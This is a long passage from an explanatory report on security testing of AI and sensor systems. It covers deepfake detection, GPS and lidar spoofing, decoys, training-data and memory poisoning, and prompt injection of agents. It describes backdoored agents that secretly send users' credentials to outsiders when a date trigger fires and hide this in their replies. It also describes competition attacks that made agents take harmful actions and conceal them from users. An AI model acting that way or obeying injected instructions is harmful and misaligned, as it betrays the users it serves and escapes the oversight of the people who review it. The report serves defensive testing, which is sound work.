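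Human reviewers are an unreliable fallback. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) cites an analysis of 56 studies in which people's overall accuracy was 55.5%, and 62% for audio. In the DF26 study, people recognised 52.6% of the fakes, which the researchers call near chance. Their ability to tell real from fake was somewhat better than that suggests, because they called only 24% of the real clips fake. The bank's rule that a clerk calls the customer back before a large transfer gives better protection, as long as the clerk uses the number on file, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a fake voice.

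### False positions and phantom obstacles

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The signals travel at the speed of light, so a timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by 300 metres. Civilian signal formats are public, and the signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can imitate and overpower them. In 2013 a University of Texas team, with the owner's consent, used false GPS signals to draw a 65-metre yacht off course without setting off an alarm on the bridge. The false signals matched the real ones at first and then slowly diverged.

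Since 2025, Europe's Galileo system has let receivers check that civilian navigation data came from its satellites. This makes forged data easier to reject, but doesn't by itself stop an attacker from recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them after a delay.

A lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing the echoes:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

An attacker who fires light back at a lidar at the right moment can add a false echo. If the false echo arrives 100 nanoseconds after the pulse, the lidar records something 15 metres away, and enough such echoes form a phantom obstacle. Other attacks make the lidar lose the echoes from a real obstacle. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses so that an attacker can't easily predict when to fire.

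#### Sensors that check each other

The usual defence is to compare sensors. The bus can check its satellite position against the distance its wheels have covered and against the signs its camera should see according to the map. Suppose it raises an alarm when the satellite and wheel estimates move more than 10 metres apart within a minute. A sudden jump of 200 metres would trigger the alarm, but a false signal that drifts by 5 metres a minute would not, even though the reported position would be 100 metres out after 20 minutes. Limiting the total difference as well would catch this, but wheel estimates also drift in normal driving, so the limit can't be very tight. Testers should try both sudden jumps and slow drifts.

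The rule for settling disagreements between the sensors determines what an attacker can do by fooling only one of them. If the bus brakes whenever either the lidar or the camera reports an obstacle, the attacker can stop it with a phantom obstacle. If it brakes only when both report one, the attacker can hide a real obstacle. A test that includes only phantom obstacles will therefore make the second rule look better than it is.

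Cross-checks also rely on attackers being unable to forge several signals consistently. With satellite, wheel, camera and lidar data, an attacker could forge any one of the four sources or any of eleven combinations of two or more. The threat model can rule some of these out. Someone at the roadside can't easily reach the wheel sensors, which leaves three single forgeries, three pairs and one attack on all three remaining sources.

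The forged signals have to be consistent with one another. For example, testers might give the bus a false position on a parallel street and place replica signs that match the map of that street. If they forged each signal independently, the contradictions could set off an alarm that a careful attacker would avoid. They should also record what the bus does after an alarm, because an emergency stop may be enough for an attacker who wants to disrupt the service.

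The cheapest approach is to alter recorded sensor data first, then repeat the successful attacks on real equipment. Tests on real navigation equipment need a cable connection or a shielded room, because broadcasting false signals in the open is illegal in most countries and could mislead nearby ships or aircraft.

### Decoys and camouflage

Military recognition systems face decoys, which imitate weapons that aren't there, and camouflage, which makes real weapons hard to find or identify. In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told *The Washington Post* that wooden replicas of US-made rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The number comes from one side in the war. It also doesn't measure how well decoys work on recognition software, because people took part in the surveillance and targeting.

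The evidence about concealment is more direct, though anecdotal. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts a trial in which eight US Marines tried to reach a robot that engineers had trained to detect people. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a small tree. The detector had learned from people walking normally, and none of these tricks required knowing how it worked. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres laid across the wings of parked planes can stop many computer vision models from identifying the aircraft.

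A good decoy test varies the quality of the decoy and the sensor used to observe it. A wooden launcher may look right in a photo but give off no engine heat and reflect radar differently from metal. Testers should report results for each type of decoy, as with masks and photos, because an enemy will build more of whichever type works.

Testers should also vary the number of decoys. Suppose a recogniser finds 95% of real launchers and mistakes 30% of decoys for real ones. With 20 launchers and no decoys, it reports 19 launchers, all real. If the enemy adds 80 decoys, it also reports 24 of those as launchers, so only 44% of its reports are correct. Its ability to recognise a launcher hasn't changed, but a commander with missiles for 20 targets now has 43 reports to choose from, most of them false. Retraining the recogniser to reject more suspected decoys also carries a risk, because the enemy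 can then disguise a real launcher as a crude decoy.

### New generators, devices and sensors

ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes in hardware or software could make earlier measurements of presentation attacks useless. One reason is that many detectors use extra sensors, such as a depth camera, and testers can't easily store and replay the combined signals, so someone has to present the fakes again. The table sets out a reasonable minimum for the bank, the bus company and a military user.

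| Change | What to rerun | What usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New voice or video generator | Fresh forgeries from that generator, both shown to the sensor and injected, at the threshold in daily use | Results for masks and printed photos; BPCER, if the detector and threshold stay the same |
| New phone camera or microphone | Every type of fake in the threat model, and trials with genuine users | Direct tests of the detector on stored media, after a sample check with the new device |
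| New app or operating system version | Injection routes, beginning with an untouched recording, and a sample of presentation attacks | The remaining presentation results, if the sample gives the same outcomes |
| New navigation receiver or lidar | Forgeries of that sensor alone and every plausible combination that includes it | Combinations without it, if the rules for comparing sensors stay the same |
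| New kind of decoy or camouflage | Trials with each sensor that the recogniser uses, at several distances | Results for older decoys |

If a supplier responds to a new generator by retraining its detector, the bank should rerun the old forgeries too, since a model can get worse at familiar fakes while it learns new ones. The bank should also run new trials with genuine users and test the detector on forgeries from at least one recent generator kept secret from the supplier. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes the same approach in the ImageCLEF 2026 contest, where detectors were tested on speech from rival teams' generators, which the organisers did not disclose in advance.

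## Deceptive data: poisoned training sets, records and retrieval sources

Deceptive data can do harm long after the attacker has left, because a false record stays in a training set or document library until somebody removes it. A caller with a cloned voice, by contrast, has to fool the bank during the call. The person who added the false record may also have had permission to do so.

### Who can write to the data

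The authorised use lists a system's data sources, so testers can start by asking who can add to each one and how soon a false entry would do damage.

| Entry point | Who could write to it | When the harm would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, mostly on text from the web | Anyone who can publish or comment on a public page | Months later, in products built on the model |
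| Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, such as past invoices | Staff, contractors, data suppliers, or whoever publishes a ready-tuned model | After the next training run, perhaps only when a trigger appears |
| User feedback, such as ratings of the council's assistant | Any visitor to the public website | After the next retraining on those ratings |
| Document store, such as the company's policy library | Employees with editing rights; outsiders whose documents staff import | When somebody asks a question that brings up the false document |
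| An agent's saved memory, such as notes about suppliers | Anyone whose emails the agent reads | In a later session, when the agent looks up the note |
| Live reports, such as road closures sent to the bus company's route planner | Drivers, other road users, the highway authority | At once, until somebody corrects the report |

A false live report differs from a physical decoy or a forged signal because it can come from a real driver's own account.

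Almost anyone can write something that might end up in pretraining data, though most attempts fail. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds for comments under web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on. When they put false comments into saved copies of such pages, text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments, and one open model project's filters passed 5.5% of the pages that remained. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would have to try about 190,000. The true number may be higher, because live sites block some automated comments.

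A cheaper route is to buy lapsed web addresses, since some image collections consist of addresses instead of stored pictures. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned pictures, at roughly $60.

There is less evidence on feedback. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers failed to plant a general backdoor when they controlled less than about 5% of the preference data (people's choices between answers). If the same share applied to the council's website and it collected 2,000 ratings a month, 100 false ratings might be enough, and one person with a script could submit those in an afternoon.

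### How a backdoor forms and why tests miss it

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and a behaviour, such as approving an invoice.
2. The attacker gets examples that pair the two into the training data.
3. During training, the model learns to link the trigger with the behaviour. The ordinary examples teach it to behave normally the rest of the time.
4. Testers try inputs that don't contain the trigger. The model performs well, and the organisation approves it.
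5. An input with the trigger arrives, and the model does what the attacker planned.

Testers get a good result at step 4 because they don't know the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a program trying 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to test them all. The trigger could also be longer, or not a phrase at all.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained agents to do ordinary software tasks correctly but also to send the user's credentials to an outsider once the system date reached 2026. In the main trials, the agents sent the credentials on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and at most 0.6% of earlier ones, and never mentioned it in their replies to the user. On 18 standard benchmarks, the larger poisoned models averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the model they started from. An organisation could have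 approved such an agent in 2025 and had a compromised system from 1 January 2026 without changing anything. Testers can move the clock forward in a copy of the system, which takes little effort but catches only date triggers.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged researchers' earlier practice of expressing the amount of poison an attacker needs as a share of the training data, which had suggested that larger datasets were safer. The team, from Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

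The researchers trained each model size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, where a token is a word or part of one. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. To teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They ran every combination three times.

They then gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what each model wrote next. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack didn't work. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. In fine-tuning,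 raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

The 250-document result does not establish a general threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as bypassing safeguards. The main experiments stopped before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. In another poisoned model, continued training on clean text weakened the backdoor. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments that Graf and colleagues tested averaged about 38 words, so 250 comments may not have the same effect.

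### What later experiments add

Later studies support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 161 fine-tuning trials and never got a working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a 2026 paper on adapters (small add-ons to existing models), reports reliable backdoors with 23 poisoned examples for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

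*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor survives the whole process of building an agent. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set so that a trigger would make the agent run an attacker's command, then gave each model three stages of clean training. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it did so on 10.5%. Writing the poisoned documents in a different style reduced these rates to 3.2% and zero, respectively.

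In that experiment, a poisoning rate of 0.1% was about 500,000 poisoned documents. In one run with 2,500, the rare-string backdoor worked on only 1.4% of requests. A few hundred documents may therefore be too few to plant a harmful action that survives further training, though nobody has shown this for the largest models.

The evidence on model size is mixed. The file-path backdoor worked on 13.1% of requests in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 92.7% in one with 4 billion. But Graf and colleagues, who planted claims favouring one brand over another, found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poison shifted preferences by 19 percentage points after pretraining and 2.6 after fine-tuning. A developer can't assume that clean fine-tuning will remove poison, or that a larger model will resist it.

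Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for one included the name Michael. Trained on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists requested without the name, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

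Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always appeared together in the poisoned data, so the model had no reason to link the behaviour to the name. The clean lists had the task without the name, which separated the two. They describe this with a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity of the two tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how readily training links the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and q = 1, the formula gives about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 clean ones. These figures are close to the experimental results, but the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the match doesn't confirm their explanation.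 Whatever the explanation, a company that tests a data supplier's file by itself can get a good result and still create a backdoor when it adds the file to its other data.

### False documents and false memories

Many assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which they search a document store for the few passages closest to a question and give the model both the passages and the question. An attacker can therefore change an answer by altering the store, without touching the training data.

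In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), researchers chose a set of questions and a wrong answer to each, then added five false texts per question to a store of millions. The attack succeeded on about 90% of the questions. The false texts' tiny share of the store hardly matters because the model reads only what the search returns. If the search returns five passages, five false ones written to match the question can displace every true one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one false text per question and claimed better results than earlier attacks. Both attacks targeted questions chosen in advance, so the results don't show that a few false texts would corrupt a store's answers in general.

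A false document can mislead an assistant without containing an instruction. Suppose somebody adds a page to the council's library stating that claimants have three months to appeal against a housing benefit decision, when they have one. A claimant who relies on the assistant's answer could miss the deadline. A filter that looks for text addressed to the assistant could catch a prompt injection, such as a page ordering it to give every claimant a certain phone number. The same filter would miss the false deadline, because that page states a rule like any other page in the library. To catch it, the filter would have to compare the page with the correct deadline.

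Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, they saw a similar difference. Rewriting removed the gibberish and repeated instructions that attackers had planted, but about two-thirds of the false claims kept their meaning.

When an agent saves notes between sessions, an attack can take effect long after the agent reads the malicious content. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes attacks in which the attacker has no direct access to the memory but controls something the assistant reads. For instance, a stranger might email the payment system that a supplier has changed banks. The agent pays nothing that day but saves the new account number, then uses it when the real invoice arrives three weeks later. *MemPoison* (2026) also covers entries that have no effect until a later request containing the trigger retrieves them.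 If testers reset the agent after each email, they would record this attack as having failed. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for memory poisoning, therefore runs over several sessions. The agent saves notes after each session and looks them up before the next.

Existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an earlier attack that got past filters because its entries looked plausible and harmless. The paper attributes the attack's claimed success rate of over 70% on most datasets largely to idealised conditions. The payment company should therefore test an agent whose memory already holds genuine notes about its suppliers.

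### Testing for false data

**Planting false records.** Testers can plant known falsehoods in a copy of the system and track what happens to each one. For the council, they might write 50 false pages, some crude and some subtle, and count how many the library's reviewers reject, how many the search returns and how many change an answer. This measures how well the safeguards work but doesn't establish whether the real library is free of false pages.

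Planting false pages can give a rough estimate of how many others the library contains. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted pages and also find eight false pages that the testers didn't plant, the library probably had about ten, since the reviewers seem to catch 80%. The estimate will be too low if real attackers write more convincing pages than the testers. Tests of training data must use a copy that includes the ordinary data too, because some poison works only in combination with it.

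**Tracing data origin.** The organisation records who supplied each item, when and through which account, and stores a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later alteration. Testers can then pick out items from unknown sources and items changed after approval. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that accept comments without a login, but they didn't test this. An item with a known origin can still be false, because a criminal with a supplier's password can submit false records that appear to come from that supplier. If a record was already false when its fingerprint was taken, the fingerprint can show only that the record hasn't changed since.

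Testers can compare a model before and after retraining by putting the same questions to both versions and examining the differences. They can spot a broad change, such as a new preference for one supplier. But they can't detect a backdoor if its trigger is missing from the questions, or poison that was already in the old version.

Pallakonda and colleagues compared the models' internals instead. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean twin by the same method but without the poisoned examples, then measured how far each had moved from the shared starting model. By their measure, the poisoned models had moved 2.20 and 1.46 times as far as their twins. They could train the twins because they knew which examples to leave out. An outside tester would need trusted data of the same kind and an accurate account of the publisher's method.

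A comparison can also be made too early to reveal a backdoor. In the trials by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor hardly showed after pretraining and emerged only when clean fine-tuning taught the model the format of an agent's conversations. A company that fine-tunes a purchased model on clean data should test the fine-tuned model, even if the original passed.

**Removing a source** is quick with a document store. If testers take out one page and the wrong deadline disappears from the assistant's answers, that page is probably the cause. With training data, they have to train another model, and the result can mislead them. Removing the clean lists would have made the German backdoor vanish, although the poison was in the other file. Removing sources one at a time may also reveal nothing if two of them contain the same falsehood. Deleting a page also does not delete notes that an agent has already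 made from it.

To test how the assistant handles conflicting evidence, testers give it both the true and the false page about appeals and record whether it reports the disagreement or silently picks one. They should also try three false pages against one true page, since anyone who can add enough pages can mislead an assistant that follows the majority. This test can't expose a false claim that nothing else in the store contradicts.

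All five tests together can't rule out a backdoor, so it makes sense to limit what a triggered model could do. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. The monitor caught every attempt to steal credentials and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions, or about 17 a day for an agent that takes 1,000 legitimate actions a day. Every attempt used the same command, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would detect other kinds of theft. The clerk's approval of payments over £500 also works without anyone knowing the trigger, as long as the model can't bypass the clerk.

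### Manipulation or an honest change

Suppose 8% of the payment company's suppliers send new bank details in one month, instead of the usual 2%. A bank may have closed its business accounts, or criminals may be impersonating the suppliers. Statistics can show that the data have changed but not why, because a true update and a false one can look identical.

The company therefore needs evidence from outside the records. It can call a sample of suppliers on the phone numbers it already holds and ask the bank whether the bank has closed any accounts. Some patterns also suggest manipulation, such as many changes from newly created email addresses, or changes only to the suppliers that receive the largest payments. But honest businesses sometimes make changes in batches too, and a patient attacker can avoid obvious patterns.

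Most alarms will be false if manipulation is rare. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 unusual changes are manipulation, and an alarm catches nine of them but also goes off for 5% of the honest changes. It will go off about 59 times, and about 15% of those alarms will be for actual manipulation. An alarm therefore justifies checking a change, but is weak grounds for accusing anyone.

An attacker can also keep each change too small to raise an alarm, as with the slowly drifting satellite signal. The company can catch this by comparing new data with a fixed set of records that outsiders can't alter, as well as with the previous month's data. Legitimate changes will eventually make that set out of date, so somebody has to update it and verify each new entry.

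Finding a trigger doesn't prove there was an attacker. Developers sometimes train a model on examples of cheating paired with a prompt that asks for it, to make the model less likely to cheat without that prompt. Clarke and colleagues found that mixing such examples with ordinary ones could turn the prompt into a trigger for wider misbehaviour. Under that prompt, 15.7% of the model's answers were misaligned (harmful or hostile, for example) when these examples made up a fifth of the training data, compared with 6.7% when they made up all of it.

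The company should correct a false account number whether a criminal or a careless clerk entered it, but the motive affects what it does next. After an honest change, it needs to check that the system still works well on the new data. After an attack, it also has to look for other records from the same source, recheck decisions made since the first of them arrived and expect another attempt. While it investigates, it can hold every payment to a new account until somebody has called the supplier, though this delays payments to honest suppliers by a day or two.

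## Malicious content: instructions hidden in what an AI agent reads

An email to the payment company can contain an instruction as well as a false account number, such as an instruction to pay an invoice at once and leave it out of the daily report. The instruction can work even when every fact in the company's records is true, because the attacker is trying to change the agent's next action directly.

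### One input for instructions and content

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that read files, send messages or move money. When a clerk asks the payment agent to deal with the morning's invoices, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The agent's software assembles one long text from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the clerk's request.
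2. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as the one that opens the inbox.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the emails to the same text.
4. The model processes the whole text again and requests another tool, such as the one that drafts payments.
5. The cycle continues until the model writes a final answer to the clerk.

A prompt injection enters at step 3 and takes effect at step 4. By then the developer's rules, the clerk's request and a stranger's email are all part of one input. The software can put markers around the email, and developers train models to ignore instructions inside such markers. But training does not guarantee that the model will ignore them, and it sometimes follows them. An attacker can also write imitation markers into the email.

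Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, attackers typed database commands into a web form, and the database ran them. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of a command before adding the user's text, so the database could no longer run that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this remedy depends on a formal grammar, which ordinary language lacks. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Perplexity's response to a NIST request for information, adds that text an agent generates as it works can become a new instruction. Nobody can therefore list all the instructions in advance.

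The damage hidden instructions can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A stranger who can't make payments for a company can still send it an email, and instructions hidden in that email could get an agent with payment access to send money. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without authority gets it to misuse the authority it has.

### Who attacks and who is harmed

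In a jailbreak, the user attacks the system and usually harms other people or the organisation that runs it, whereas a prompt injection comes from an outsider or a colleague and often harms the user. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, stresses that the user of a hijacked agent has done nothing wrong. An attack is still a prompt injection if the user pastes the malicious text into the chat, as long as someone else wrote it to mislead them.

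Testers can therefore decide which tests a use needs by asking who can type requests and who can write the content.

| Authorised use | Jailbreak tests | Prompt injection tests |
|---|---|---|
| A public writing assistant with no tools, files or web access | Yes, because anyone can be the user | Only for text that users paste in |
| The council's assistant on its public website | Yes, because any visitor can try to extract confidential guidance | Yes, if it reads visitors' uploads or pages that outsiders can change; otherwise only for staff who can edit its library |
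| The policy summariser | A few, since the company can trace staff who misuse it | Yes, for anyone who can edit or supply a document |
| The payment agent | Only for staff who can give it requests | Yes, for anyone with an email address |

A good result against attacks typed directly into the chat is little evidence that an AI system will resist instructions hidden in content it reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% against direct attacks in OpenAI's tests, but that attacks in content an agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The two sets of attacks differed, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the difference in difficulty.

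### CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025 and updated it that December. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The study used Anthropic's October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models that best resisted such attacks at the time.

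The tests used AgentDojo, a free test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the chat program Slack and a bank. In each trial, the agent has a legitimate task from its user, such as summarising messages, and comes across content with instructions for a different, malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

CAISI's staff first spent several days fixing errors in AgentDojo and adding attacks with more serious consequences. One was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address, which would give the attacker control of the user's computer. Others were meant to make it send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, or send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently followed the malicious instructions in all three types of attack.

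#### From 11% to 81%

The upgraded model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor had. The strongest of them succeeded in 11% of trials. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of trials on workspace tasks the teams had kept back for testing.

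Holding back some tasks for testing matters because an attack can exploit a quirk of the task used to develop it. If the red team had reported results on its practice tasks, the 81% might have reflected many rounds of adjustment to a few cases. CAISI also tried the new attacks in the travel, Slack and banking settings, which it had not used to develop them, and the attacks worked there too. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the company's set-up, and could practise on an ordinary office assistant before emailing the payment agent.

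Both measurements were of the same model, so its apparent resistance was mostly specific to the older attacks.

#### Five tasks and one average

CAISI looked more closely at five malicious tasks:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a stranger a login code
- sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day
- emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

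The average success rate across the five was 57% with one attempt at each attack. It rose to 80% with 25 attempts, because a model can respond differently each time it receives the same input. The second figure is the better measure of risk when an attacker can send 25 emails at almost no cost.

Neither average shows which tasks succeeded. The malicious program succeeded often and could enable many further attacks. File theft succeeded much less often, but CAISI warned against dismissing it because one success would do so much damage. The average gave a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as either of these.

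An average can even improve while the system becomes more dangerous. Suppose the payment company tests three malicious goals before and after a model update:

| Attacker's goal | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Add a strange phrase to a reply | 90% | 30% |
| Forward an invoice to a stranger | 8% | 10% |
| Pay the attacker's account | 2% | 20% |
| Average | 33% | 20% |

The average has fallen by 13 percentage points, but attackers now get paid ten times as often. The company should set a separate limit for each harmful outcome and withdraw approval if the payment rate exceeds its limit, whatever the average is.

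### How newer models fare

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, and newer models do better in published tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic was comparing its own model with rivals, so independent confirmation would be useful. The 2.0% can't be compared with CAISI's 81% because the tasks and attacks were different.

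A model's results vary with the environment it works in. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with added safeguards, but VentureBeat found that Anthropic's own figures for browsing were far worse. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, but that result applies to Anthropic's own software. In earlier browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. A company that builds its own agent on the same model may not get those safeguards, so it should look for the figure for the model alone.

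*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, had less encouraging results. A language model acting as judge found that the agent was compromised in 19.6% of attack runs, on average across the models tested. A rule-based check gave 15.4%, so a change in results between two test reports may come partly from a change in judging method.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents but take no actions. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the injected instructions in 10.7% of cases on average, while three small models that anyone can download did so in more than 83%. Sonnet 5 followed four kinds of instruction in only 0% to 5% of cases, so it must have followed at least one other kind in more than 10.7%. The company would need to know which kind before relying on the average.

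### A public competition against 13 models

CAISI's small red team attacked one model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that Gray Swan organised with government institutes and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 different attack attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

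In the 41 scenarios, agents used tools such as email and shopping services, wrote software, or operated a computer through its screen. Participants could alter one piece of content, such as a product review or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, they had to get the agent to take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

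#### Success rates by model

The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. Overall, attacks succeeded most often when agents were using tools (4.82%), followed by operating a computer (3.13%) and writing software (2.51%). This order does not hold for every model, since attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded more often when it was operating a computer (1.1%) than when it was using tools (0.6%).

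Measured by scenario, the 0.5% becomes 35%, because participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

The requirement to hide the attack lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer met the requirement in about half of those cases. For Opus 4.5, the share was only about a quarter. The payment company should use the higher figure, which counts every harmful action, because a completed payment to a criminal is a loss whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards. Concealment still matters because a clerk who approves payments from the agent's summary may see nothing wrong. The clerk needs to see the original invoice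 and the destination account, taken directly from the accounting software.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success was weak and could easily have arisen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores but very different attack success rates. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models resisted attacks better, which suggests that the developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

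Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. The organisers had also asked for outside filters to be switched off. However, the rates average over beginners and experts, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. A skilled attacker might succeed more than 0.5% of the time even with less information, and one who can send follow-up messages has options the competition didn't allow.

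#### Which attacks transferred

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's own summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, highlights the same one-way pattern.

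Some attacks needed hardly any adaptation. One template, which presented the agent's work as a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes of wording. Dziemian and colleagues think such attacks exploit a common feature of how developers train models to follow instructions.

A company with a limited budget should therefore begin with attacks that have beaten the most resistant models available. If it uses attacks that beat an old or weak model and they all fail, it has learned very little. It should also run each attack several times. Some successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so a single failure may be luck.

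The collection will become out of date. Gray Swan planned to hold new competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and models. Developers have begun to use the arena before releasing their models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists the arena among the outside evaluations of the company's first model.

### Defences that restrict actions

Training a model to refuse malicious instructions, or adding a filter to detect them, can make attacks succeed less often but gives no guarantee, and attackers who adapted to such defences have broken many of them. Another approach is to accept that attackers will sometimes mislead the model and to limit what it can then do. Ordinary software between the model and its tools checks each requested action against a set of rules and blocks any action that breaks them. The £500 threshold for automatic payments is a simple defence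 of this type.

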